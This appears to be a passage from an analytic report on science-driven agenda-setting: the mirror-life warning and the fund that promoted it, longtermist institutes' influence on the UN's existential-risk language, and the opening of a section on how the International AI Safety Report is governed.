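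Before their warning became public, the scientists briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments, the United Nations and research funders in Brazil. They also reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes.

### The fund and its conferences

To continue the work, members of the group co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that supports research and discussion on the risk. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The Sloan Foundation's grant record, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, lists Wagstaff's name with a 2024 award for "scientist-led dialogues". The fund's director, James Smith, is one of the 38 authors and previously worked on biosecurity at two think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND. Eleven of the authors form its advisory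 committee. In its *Expression of Interest*, a notice to possible recruits, the fund said it planned to hire in several areas over the following months.

In early 2025, participants at a conference commemorating the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering signed an entreaty stating that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the fund organised the first international conference on mirror life that June, and the University of Manchester held a technical workshop in September.

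The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a two-day workshop at the end of September, at the fund's request and expense. Two American universities hosted another workshop with support from the fund and the US National Institutes of Health, and more than 125 people attended, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). In April 2026 the fund sponsored a session at an immunology conference, where Relman and Michael Kay, another author, gave talks (AAI, 2026).

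In the week of the Manchester workshop, *Nature* published a commentary in which Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, asked whether anyone should stop research like his. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) noted the timing. But critics such as Zhu had no comparable organisation to arrange meetings.

### What each body recommended

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a group of experts that advises the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, made the strongest recommendation, a "precautionary global moratorium". The committee's recommendations do not bind UNESCO's member states, though press reports sometimes attribute this one to UNESCO as a whole. The committee had set up a working group on synthetic biology in September 2023, over a year before the *Science* article, so its interest in the wider field predated the warning (UNESCO's International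 Bioethics Committee, 2024). The working group heard experts in private sessions, which makes it harder to tell who drew its attention to mirror life.

WHO was more restrained and did not call for a moratorium. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published on 5 February 2026, said that creating mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm" and offered few foreseeable benefits. WHO referred governments to its 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences and said it was following the science carefully.

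The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, on 9 March 2026. According to the summary of the brief, governments should act together well before the technology is feasible. They could, for example, set up a dedicated global forum to define "red lines" and strengthen safety and monitoring. The summary quotes the brief as saying that "in some scenarios, mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's web page for a project described below, quotes a similar sentence from the Board without the words "in some scenarios". Both sentences may well appear in the brief, but a diplomat who saw only the second would think the Board was more certain than it was.

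Action on mirror life under the Biological Weapons Convention has gone no further than discussion. BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) listed a ban on mirror cell research through the Convention among several ideas "being considered". The Convention would be poorly suited to such a ban. It already forbids developing a mirror organism as a weapon, but it permits work with germs for peaceful purposes, which is what the scientists who wanted to make mirror bacteria intended.

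National governments and academies mostly tried to define the problem. In January 2025, a month after the warning, British officials held an expert roundtable. The UK Government's resulting note, *Mirror life*, called for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can replicate itself, so that regulation would not stifle useful research. Britain's public research funder then added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

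The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the September workshop, contains no official recommendations. It reports the opinions of individual speakers, who disagreed. One thought a mirror version of a key cell component might be a red line, while another considered it premature to identify ways to reduce the risk.

No government has imposed a moratorium in response to these statements. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Biologist that he was disappointed not to have seen one immediately. But some funders, including the Sloan Foundation, announced that they would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. No research group is known to be trying to make one, according to BBC Science Focus.

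### Why the warning travelled fast

The chemists at Purdue made a similar point in 1992 without any such response. This is partly because the science has since advanced, so the danger no longer seems purely theoretical. Public alarm does not explain much of the difference. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago who heard about the findings before publication, expected an outcry but told Zadeh that "nobody really noticed".

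Officials had an unusual reason to trust the scientists who gave the warning, because several were arguing against their own research. Adamala and Glass could have expected grants and attention for building mirror cells, but they asked funders to stop paying for that work. In the dispute over gene drives, by contrast, critics could point out that the scientists who opposed a moratorium worked for institutions with a stake in the technology.

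Their sacrifice had limits, however. Kay's laboratory develops drugs from mirror molecules, and another author, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. The recommendations would not restrict this work. It is also easier to give up a project at least ten years from success than one about to succeed. This does not make the authors insincere, but a request to stop making mirror drugs would have been a harder test.

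The technical report gave officials and critics a detailed argument to examine. A secretariat with few scientists could cite a published analysis instead of a conversation with a concerned scientist, and an immunologist who disagreed could identify the step that seemed wrong. The report's detail and its authors' reputations made the warning credible, in Cash and colleagues' sense, to people who could not check the biology themselves.

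Adam Day of the United Nations University said at a discussion in Geneva that regulators often pay serious attention to a technology only after markets depend on it, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Mirror life was an exception because nobody sells mirror bacteria, so no company stood to lose a product. Oehm pointed out that the debate is also easier than most because mirror molecules, which have many uses, carry little risk, unlike mirror bacteria, which are very dangerous and have few uses.

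Finally, the fund's staff could keep raising the subject with scientists and officials after the first headlines. University researchers rarely have time to organise a series of conferences on another continent. Without the fund, UNESCO's committee might still have discussed mirror life in its work on synthetic biology, but so many meetings would probably not have taken place in so short a time.

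### How likely, how near and at what cost

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant germs. Other sceptics note that sugars called glycans exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both.

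Timothy Hand, an immunologist and co-author, at first had a similar reaction, since mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response. Cells detect invaders with chiral receptors, so a mirror bacterium might never trigger the response that leads to effective antibodies. Adamala and colleagues also cited experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both sets of results can be right, because the response may vary between molecules. Neither shows what would happen if a whole mirror bacterium multiplied inside an animal.

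Perrin's point about antibiotics answers the threat to people better than the threat to nature. The authors accept that countermeasures might give limited or local protection, but doubt that anyone could deliver them to wild animals, forests and soils on a sufficient scale. WHO was also less hopeful than Perrin about patients. It expected only a few existing antibiotics to work and thought new ones would be difficult to make and distribute quickly.

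A lack of food might also limit mirror bacteria, because they would struggle to digest much of what other organisms produce. The scientists who issued the warning acknowledge this, but reply that some ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators could make up for a poorer diet. Participants in the National Academies workshop listed survival in natural environments as an unanswered question.

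Both sides place mirror organisms beyond present-day science. Zhu says they lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and two of the warning's authors, writing in Think Global Health, put them 10 to 30 years away. The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranks mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity, although he wants the discussion to continue. Oehm answers that if people wait too long to discuss the work, researchers will already have done it. The pace of international negotiations supports his answer to some extent, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent four years trying to design one scientific committee.

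The possible harm to medicine depends on which research governments restrict. Much of the argument concerns mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures that make a cell's proteins. Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than ordinary chemistry. Adamala considers them a natural place to stop because she thinks the remaining steps towards a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a mirror organism. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

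Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if researchers never put them into a living organism or a synthetic cell. Oehm wants a wider safety margin, arguing that if the line is drawn just short of a mirror bacterium, someone who crosses it only slightly has already put the world at risk.

Esvelt says that a small fraction of the economy is not worth the risk of losing "the entire future of humanity". People who give less weight to distant generations may not accept that reasoning, but they can still oppose mirror bacteria, which would offer little benefit and might kill people alive today. The case against mirror ribosomes might depend more on his reasoning, because giving them up could mean losing useful drugs to reduce a risk of unknown size.

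The scientists invited criticism, but their recommendation puts the burden of proof on critics, who cannot perform the decisive experiment on whether mirror bacteria are safe without making them. Smaller experiments could still narrow the disagreement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, or which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, without making anything close to a mirror bacterium.

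### Did anyone check independently?

WHO relied heavily on the people who had raised the alarm. For analysis of the risk, its document refers readers only to the *Science* article and the technical report. It calls mirror life "a radical departure from known life", a phrase that also appears in the article's abstract. WHO thanks its own advisory group on the life sciences, whose members may have examined the evidence closely. It notes that the scientists who raised the alarm welcomed counterarguments, but does not mention that others, such as Perrin, dispute the danger.

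The UN Scientific Advisory Board's usual consultation and peer review were more likely to provide an independent check. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that works with the Board, described the brief as examining the strength of the evidence. But a short brief based on existing research cannot replace a new risk assessment.

The National Academies had expertise and a reputation for independence, but they depended on the fund for this project. The fund requested the workshop and was its only listed sponsor, and the organisers thanked it for support "in forming the scope for our project". Even so, the meeting was not one-sided. None of the eight members of the planning committee had signed the *Science* article, and one of its chairs had invented a laboratory technique that uses mirror DNA. Most of the first day covered the science and uses of mirror molecules. Smith, Esvelt and Wagstaff spoke, but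 so did Ellington, and the published record includes the comment that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking".

A workshop record is still much weaker than a National Academies consensus study, in which a committee weighs the evidence and reaches joint findings that outside experts then review. A publicly funded consensus study of mirror life, with a scope that the fund had no part in setting, would come closer to an independent assessment, and the governments that paid for early mirror research could easily afford one.

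The Geneva discussion, held at WHO, also covered funding. GESDA summarised the issue as "Who funds the science, and who funds the alarm?" Mainstream public bodies had paid for the early research, while philanthropies and networks with longtermist views had been associated with the campaign about its risks. An audience member asked how other countries could hold a dozen states to their word if only those states could afford the research and they agreed on the red lines among themselves. The fund can make the discussion more international by paying for conferences, but it cannot give other countries a vote.

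None of this is agenda capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The fund's support for the meetings was public, no body is known to have set aside its members' requests to make room for mirror life, and a ban on mirror bacteria would not obviously enrich the people who proposed it. It is good agenda-setting to bring a neglected danger to officials' attention with a detailed argument that others can challenge. But the bodies also relied on the same group to judge how serious the danger is, which was less satisfactory and is better described as dependence.

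That dependence may grow. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, has convened an international working group to recommend where to place guardrails and what governments and multilateral bodies should do. The fund provides its secretariat. Two of the group's four co-chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the *Science* article, and a third, Margaret Hamburg, is co-president of the InterAcademy Partnership, one of the UN Board's network institutions. The group's task is to prevent the creation of mirror life, so it starts from the conclusion that the danger is real. If international bodies adopt its proposals before anyone else has assessed the risk in depth, they will be relying largely on one circle of experts for both the judgment that mirror life is dangerous and the plan for preventing it.

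## Existential risk in the UN Secretary-General's reform agenda

The scientists who warned about mirror life wanted international bodies to act on one danger. A few philosophers and policy researchers wanted the United Nations to take up existential risk as a subject in its own right, covering anything that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The term appeared in September 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres's programme for reforming the organisation, and three years later in the Pact for the Future, which the member states negotiated.

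### From Oxford and Helsinki to the UN

Finland's foreign ministry paid for an early plan to interest the UN in existential risk, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017). The plan came from a collaboration between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes efforts to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 ideas, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped the six authors choose three: research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and building international attention to existential risk as a whole.

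The project suggested a resolution of the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. It also suggested reports, training courses, a representative for future generations and a UN office for existential risk reduction. The project did not expect a resolution to change much by itself, because most governments would carry on as before. But negotiators could cite it later, and diplomats would learn about the subject while arguing over the text.

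They also thought such efforts could backfire. A weak commissioner or office might lead everyone else to stop thinking about the problem, and a badly framed campaign would be hard to undo. They advised someone in the international community to set up an advocacy group, which a skilful team could probably fund with private money. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which opened in Geneva in 2021, closely fits that description, though the recommendation may not have influenced its founders.

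The 2020 *Human Development Report*, from the UN Development Programme, included a seven-page essay on existential risk by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. When the institute announced the essay, Ord said that the UN already did a lot about individual dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons, but less "on existential risk as a whole". The essay did not commit any government to anything, but it meant that officials drafting the Secretary-General's report the following year could find the concept in a UN publication.

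Ord also advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the institute by one of its researchers. Ord stressed that "future generations" should mean more than today's young people, and that international institutions should start preparing for disasters worse than COVID-19, including ones that could end humanity. The next *Human Development Report* carried a second essay, Ord's *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022). By existential security he means lasting safety from all existential risks.

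### The wording of 2021

Member states asked for *Our Common Agenda* in a declaration marking the UN's 75th anniversary. Guterres responded with 69 proposals on subjects from vaccines to outer space. In the section on major risks, he wrote that some "are even existential", because nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He added that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals increased the danger of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks". He called for better definitions of these risks but did not want governments to wait for them before acting.

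Several proposals resembled ideas in the 2017 report. Guterres wanted a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a declaration on future generations and a report on global risks every five years. A "Futures Lab" would help the UN and governments plan ahead. He also suggested that the Trusteeship Council could speak for people not yet born. This UN organ had supervised territories on their way to independence and had been inactive since the last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994.

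Guterres's time horizon was much shorter than that of the Oxford philosophers. He wrote about the 10.9 billion people expected to be born this century, and his envoy would represent those born "over the coming century", whereas the Global Priorities Project had based its argument on a future that might last a million years or more. *Our Common Agenda* also describes the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale as "an existential risk to humanity". Disinformation can do great harm, but it is hard to see how it could cause extinction on its own, so this is not what Ord means by the term. The report seems to have adopted the term without always keeping its definition.

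### The Simon Institute's method

In a review of its first year, the Simon Institute wrote that Ord had helped introduce the concept of existential risk to *Our Common Agenda*, along with staff of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It said they had done so "thanks to their personal contacts" in the Secretary-General's office.

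The Simon Institute published the review on an online forum for effective altruists and used it to ask for donations, so the institute stated its aims more frankly than most papers written for diplomats do. It saw a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" at the heart of international institutions. It worked on risk in general rather than on particular threats, partly to avoid "being branded as too partisan". Because different UN bodies use the language of security, development, sustainability or human rights, the institute adapted its language to each audience and planned studies to test its messages. It also said it had to be open with every side about these choices.

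Adapting one's language to the audience is normal in diplomacy, and a researcher who explains pandemics to a disarmament delegate in terms of security deceives nobody. The briefing would become stealth advocacy, in Pielke's sense, if the organisation behind it hid its cause. Publishing the review on a forum for effective altruists made that cause easy to find, although few delegates are likely to read the forum.

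The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *SI OCA Plan*, an internal strategy from July 2022, is more detailed. Outsiders can rarely read an adviser's working plan, and this one includes targets and estimates of effort. The institute judged 15 of the 69 proposals relevant to its mission, two fewer than in its review a few months earlier, and gave priority to seven.

| Entry point | What the institute wanted | Planned effort |
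|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | Recommendations that take account of the long term, and a lasting relationship with the board | High |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | An accurate account of catastrophic and existential risks | High |
| Global Digital Compact | Attention to the safety of highly advanced AI | Low to medium |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Mention of existential risks, and a definition that reaches beyond 2100 | Low to medium |
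| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Mention of existential risks, and a mandate covering people not yet born | Low |
| Summit of the Future | Influence on the story told about the future, mainly through the other entry points | Not separately rated |
| World Social Summit | Influence on the UN's goals after 2030 | None yet |

The institute called its approach "pull" and "push". Under "pull", it would start from what UN offices were already doing and offer them useful studies and briefings. Under "push", it would use retreats, briefings and dinners, like the one it had arranged in Geneva in 2021, to persuade officials and governments of the value of ideas from its own field. The difference matters for agenda capture because the institute chooses the subject of a dinner it hosts, but not of a paper on disaster risk that a UN office has requested.

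One member of the institute's small staff was to work on the advisory board's report as a research fellow at the United Nations University's policy research centre. He would brief the board and write papers for it, including one on AI. The institute also planned to have three other groups contribute to two of the papers and review them: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI (which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute) and the Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers. This would have given the board much of the available expertise at little cost. But reviewers who shared the institute's concerns were better placed to find errors of detail than to question whether existential risk deserved so much of the board's time.

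The institute's first specific aim was to preserve the "existential risk narrative by avoiding its dilution". It worried that governments or others might water the concept down, politicise it or use it for other ends. From a philosopher's point of view this worry is reasonable, because a term that covers both extinction and false news articles is of little use. But governments may see such changes as ordinary negotiation. A small island state that wants a passage on existential risk to mention rising seas is bringing its own circumstances into the text, as UN members are entitled to do.

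Besides supplying expertise, the institute intended to build an alliance of states that supported *Our Common Agenda*, with a focus on developing countries, because no government had yet become a clear champion of it. This is ordinary advocacy, and it is legitimate if those states know who is organising them and why. But it carries the same risk as the gene drive forum, because a UN office could mistake coordinated delegations for independent ones.

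### Testing the claim of influence

The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references*, a list of contributions and sources for *Our Common Agenda*, includes Ord's book *The Precipice*. It also includes *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a contribution from the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. That paper thanks Ord, among others, for time and expertise. His ideas could therefore have reached the report in at least three ways: through his book, the foundation's paper and his own advice.

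The same list does not name the Cambridge centre or the Future of Life Institute. The Simon Institute's account could still be true, since the UN described the list as incomplete and a conversation with a personal contact would not normally appear on it. But the claim about those two organisations depends on a statement by a colleague who was raising money for similar work and had reason to believe that such contacts succeed.

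The wording gives some support to the claim. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project wrote that with nuclear weapons humanity "gained the practical capacity to bring about its own extinction". *Our Common Agenda* states that humanity "acquired the power to bring about its own extinction" with the nuclear age. The sentences are similar, but scientists and writers had been making the same point since the 1950s, so a UN speechwriter could have written the second one without help from Oxford researchers.

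A better clue is that *Our Common Agenda* put nuclear war, pandemics, technological accidents and environmental disasters in one category. The UN had long worked on these separately. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project complained that international bodies paid little attention to the most extreme forms of these dangers or to what they had in common, and Ord was still making a similar point in 2020. The 2021 report called them existential risks, the term that Ord and his colleagues used.

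The UN's concern for future generations, by contrast, long predates the institutes. The Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, published a report on their needs in 2013. Guterres credited Ban with the idea of an envoy. The Global Priorities Project had cited both the UNESCO declaration and Ban's report before the UN drew on the institutes' work.

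Ban's report also shows how much timing matters. It resembled *Our Common Agenda*, as the Simon Institute noted in its plan, but received little attention from member states, which were busy negotiating the Sustainable Development Goals. Guterres wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had made global disaster easy to imagine and probably explains much of the difference in reception. But the institutes had also grown between 2013 and 2021, and Ord's book had appeared in 2020, so comparing the two reports cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from that of the advisers. The pandemic alone would not explain the choice of words either, because a report can call for better preparation without mentioning extinction.

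By late 2022, UN officials had sought to distance themselves from effective altruism, according to *In short, longtermism has arrived*, an explainer for the news site Devex (Lynch, 2022). They pointed out that the UN Charter and hundreds of General Assembly resolutions already defended people in the future. One official added that the Futures Lab looked five to ten years ahead, not thousands or millions.

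The officials had a good case about future generations, but they also had a motive to keep readers from associating the Secretary-General's programme with Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's richest supporters. His cryptocurrency exchange had just collapsed, and prosecutors had charged him with fraud. Lynch also reported that Ord had advised the UN, and the officials' appeal to the Charter does not contradict that.

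Even people inside the UN disagreed about where the ideas came from. One insider told Lynch that some contributors were inspired by *The Ministry for the Future*, a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson about an agency that defends people not yet born. Another official said the book had no influence on the main authors and that any similarities were coincidental. Given this disagreement, outsiders should be careful about claiming exactly how much a few conversations influenced the agenda.

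On this evidence, Ord and his colleagues probably helped to bring the term existential risk into *Our Common Agenda* and to group very different dangers under it. That is a real achievement for a few researchers, but the evidence that they were responsible for the envoy, the declaration or the wider interest in future generations is much weaker.

### Objections from governments

Some low- and middle-income countries were suspicious of the whole programme. According to Lynch, they saw it as a gimmick to rebrand existing work and draw attention away from rich countries' failure to pay more for climate action and development. A government that cannot pay for clinics or flood defences may agree that extinction would be terrible and still reasonably ask why the UN is discussing people of the next century while promises to people alive today remain unmet.

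The institutes' answer was that engineered pandemics and nuclear war would kill poor people alive today as well as prevent future lives. This argument is strongest for proposals that would help both groups, such as disease surveillance, and weaker for a new envoy or another report, which would take up the time of small missions and bring them no money. The Simon Institute recognised part of the problem, writing that developing countries had in effect been given the task of speaking for future generations without the resources to do it. It wanted to support them, but that support would have come from people who already had a view about what future generations needed.

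In its plan, the Simon Institute reported Russia's complaint that "selected elites", rather than member states, might set the agenda of the planned Summit of the Future. The complaint was convenient for a government that often resists new UN activities, but the plan partly supports it. The institute, a small private organisation, intended to influence several parts of the programme at once through people whom no government had chosen. But the complaint omits how much control governments kept. Germany and Namibia led the negotiations for the summit, and member states had it postponed from 2023 to 2024. The United States and other leading members of the Security Council effectively blocked the proposal for the Trusteeship Council because they did not want to reopen the Charter.

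Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank on conflict, told Lynch that the long-term perspective was "a fascinating thing to discuss at a diplomatic dinner party" but not something that diplomats based their work on the next morning. He thought that shrinking budgets and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed governments to focus on the shorter term.

### What became of the seven entry points

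The advisory board, led by former leaders Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, reported first, publishing *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* in April 2023. One of its main themes was "anticipatory action" against risks that cross borders, which is close to what the Simon Institute wanted. But Guterres had already asked the UN to anticipate such risks in 2021, so we can't tell from the theme how much the institute's fellow contributed. The United Nations University remained interested in the subject, and its paper *Human Proof Our Global Governance System* cites *The Precipice* and an article by Ord, Sandberg and a colleague on estimating the risk of very unlikely disasters. These citations are modest but verifiable evidence of outside researchers' influence.

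Before the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders published an open letter, *Long view leadership on existential threats*, calling on leaders to address dangers that no country could tackle alone.

On 22 September the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with 56 actions and two annexes, according to the Stimson Center's *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (2025). Russia had proposed a last-minute amendment against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. By then many of the developing countries that had doubted the programme had a stake in its result, which included promises on development finance and Africa's place in the Security Council.

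In the Pact's introduction, the leaders use the language the institutes wanted, warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Because member states negotiated the text, it carries more weight than a report by the Secretary-General, and diplomats can now quote it to one another, as the Global Priorities Project had hoped in 2017. But none of the 56 actions is meant to define existential risk or reduce it as a single problem, and there is no office for it. The actions deal with nuclear weapons, new technologies and global shocks separately, much as the UN did before.

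The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, promised an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments about governing it. These commitments are more concrete than anything in the Pact about existential risk in general. The Simon Institute had planned only a low to medium effort on the Compact, mainly a written submission and a meeting. By 2024, many governments, companies and campaigners were also pressing for action on AI. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a few months after the institute wrote its plan, probably did more to put AI on diplomats' agendas than any submission could.

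The Declaration on Future Generations was the other annex. A few months earlier, *Long-term governance* (2024), an article by SOIF, a non-profit that promotes long-term planning, had named existential risks among the main considerations for the text, along with climate change, new technologies and long-term development. In the adopted version, governments promise to manage the risks of new technologies and make more use of foresight, but they do not promise a specific sum or set a measurable target.

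The definition of future generations is closer to what the institute wanted. The negotiated text defines them as "all those generations that do not yet exist", with no end date, so people born after 2100 count. Yet Our Future Agenda's *Declaration on Future Generations*, an explainer written by supporters for the public, describes them as people yet to be born in this century. This suggests that the wording mattered more to a few specialists than to most of the declaration's advocates.

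The Secretary-General's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations got less support. In the declaration, governments took note of it, which in diplomatic language is neither approval nor refusal. A Secretary-General can appoint an envoy on his own authority, but the envoy needs staff, money and governments willing to listen, and the declaration guaranteed none of these. The Global Priorities Project warned in 2017 that other politicians could easily ignore a weak representative. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so any envoy's influence will depend largely on his successor.

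For the global risk report, published in July 2025, the UN asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks, including how important each was and how well prepared international institutions were to deal with it. This made the report more representative than a paper by a few specialists, but less suited to the Simon Institute's main purpose. A survey measures which dangers people worry about, and people tend to worry most about those they have already experienced. It cannot establish how likely an engineered pandemic is to kill everyone, and averaging 1,100 opinions may obscure the few from people who have studied the question.

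The World Social Summit met in Doha in November 2025. Governments adopted a declaration on poverty, work and social inclusion, the subjects of the first such summit in 1995. The institute had no information about the meeting in 2022, but had thought it might become a turning point that shaped the UN's goals after 2030. The summit mainly addressed the concerns of the countries that had been wary of *Our Common Agenda*.

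Five of the seven entry points led to a published report or an agreed text on roughly the subject the institute had expected. That is a respectable result for *Our Common Agenda*, but it does not measure the institute's success, because the institute chose these proposals partly for being tractable, and the Secretary-General's staff and the member states would have completed most of them anyway. A better measure is whether the texts differ from what governments would otherwise have written. The two most likely differences are the phrase in the Pact's introduction and the open-ended definition in the declaration. The General Assembly is due to review progress in 2028, which will test both in practice.

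### How the institutes judge their own impact

Every organisation discussed here has described its own influence, and none is a neutral judge of it. Sandberg says at the start of his history of the Future of Humanity Institute that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. He lists Ord's advice to the UN and the British prime minister's use of Ord's book in a speech to the General Assembly. Others can confirm both facts, which show that Ord had access to the UN and that his book drew attention, but neither shows that a government changed a policy.

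Such lists can also make an event sound grander than it was. Sandberg writes that Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, "was invited to address the UN 70th General Assembly". Bostrom did speak about AI at the UN in October 2015, years before most diplomats took an interest, but he spoke at an event on AI and security that Georgia and a UN research institute held during the Assembly's session. A reader might think he addressed all the member states.

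In its first-year review, the Simon Institute asked what would have happened without it. It promised a more systematic assessment later in 2022 and an evaluation after the summit. One critical reader replied that the institute's share of the credit was unclear because it worked mostly through collaborations. He suggested thinking in terms of Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each participant in a joint result with what they add, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined.

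The method is hard to apply to a UN report, because nobody can rerun the drafting without Ord or without the pandemic, but it does expose a common error. Suppose Ord, the United Nations Foundation, the two other institutes and the Simon Institute each correctly say they helped bring existential risk into the UN's programme. If each then claims the whole result as its own when reporting to donors, the same success is counted five times, and a donor who supports several of them may greatly overestimate the influence its money has bought.

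British universities also record their influence for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide how the government distributes research money. Universities such as Cambridge and Oxford submit case studies of how their work has affected the world outside academia. These are more disciplined than a post asking for donations, because the university has to link the effect to specific research and name sources that could corroborate it. But the university chooses which cases to submit, and it will leave out a briefing that nobody used. A grateful letter from an official can also show that advice was welcome without showing that it changed a decision.

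The Global Priorities Project acknowledged in 2017 that the UN could carry out all of the project's suggestions for building attention to existential risk without any tangible result, and that the risk might fall a great deal without the UN's involvement. It still considered the effort worthwhile, because the effort might persuade one senior person to make preventing human extinction their life's work. This reason is plausible, but such an effect might take decades to appear, and an evaluation soon after a summit would miss it.

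Evidence of the more immediate effects would be easier to collect. The Secretary-General's office could publish outside experts' comments alongside successive drafts, as the UN's climate panel does with its reports. Readers could then see whether the phrase about existential risks was added after a comment from Oxford or was already in the first draft. The institutes could also release the advice they gave, including the parts that officials ignored.

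## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they create and ways to reduce them. Scientists from outside government do most of the writing, the British government provides much of the staff, and representatives of about 30 countries comment on the drafts. The organisers published rules for producing the report, and every edition names its contributors, so it is easier to examine than *Our Common Agenda*, where outsiders can only estimate how much a few researchers' advice influenced the text.

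### Three editions in two years

Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a shared assessment of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and sits on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. His team had six months to produce an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and has since published two full editions.

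| Edition | Experts involved | Who nominated advisory panel members | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Delhi |

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced early results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio himself had thought out of reach. He added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

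Later that year the team began to publish shorter updates between editions because, as Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The second, in November, covered risk management. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in a year, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but nobody could be sure how well the frameworks worked.

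### How the team produces an edition

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the interim and first full editions. The government said the principles drew on best practice in similar projects, such as the UN's climate panel. But they give one person, Bengio, far more power. He decides what the report covers, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the content, including the wording.

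An Expert Advisory Panel represents the countries and international organisations that support the project. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. It cannot appoint a writer, insert a sentence or stop publication. When members disagree about a passage, Bengio and the secretariat try to find wording that everyone can accept, and if they fail, Bengio decides. Members then see a nearly final version and can ask for any remaining objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

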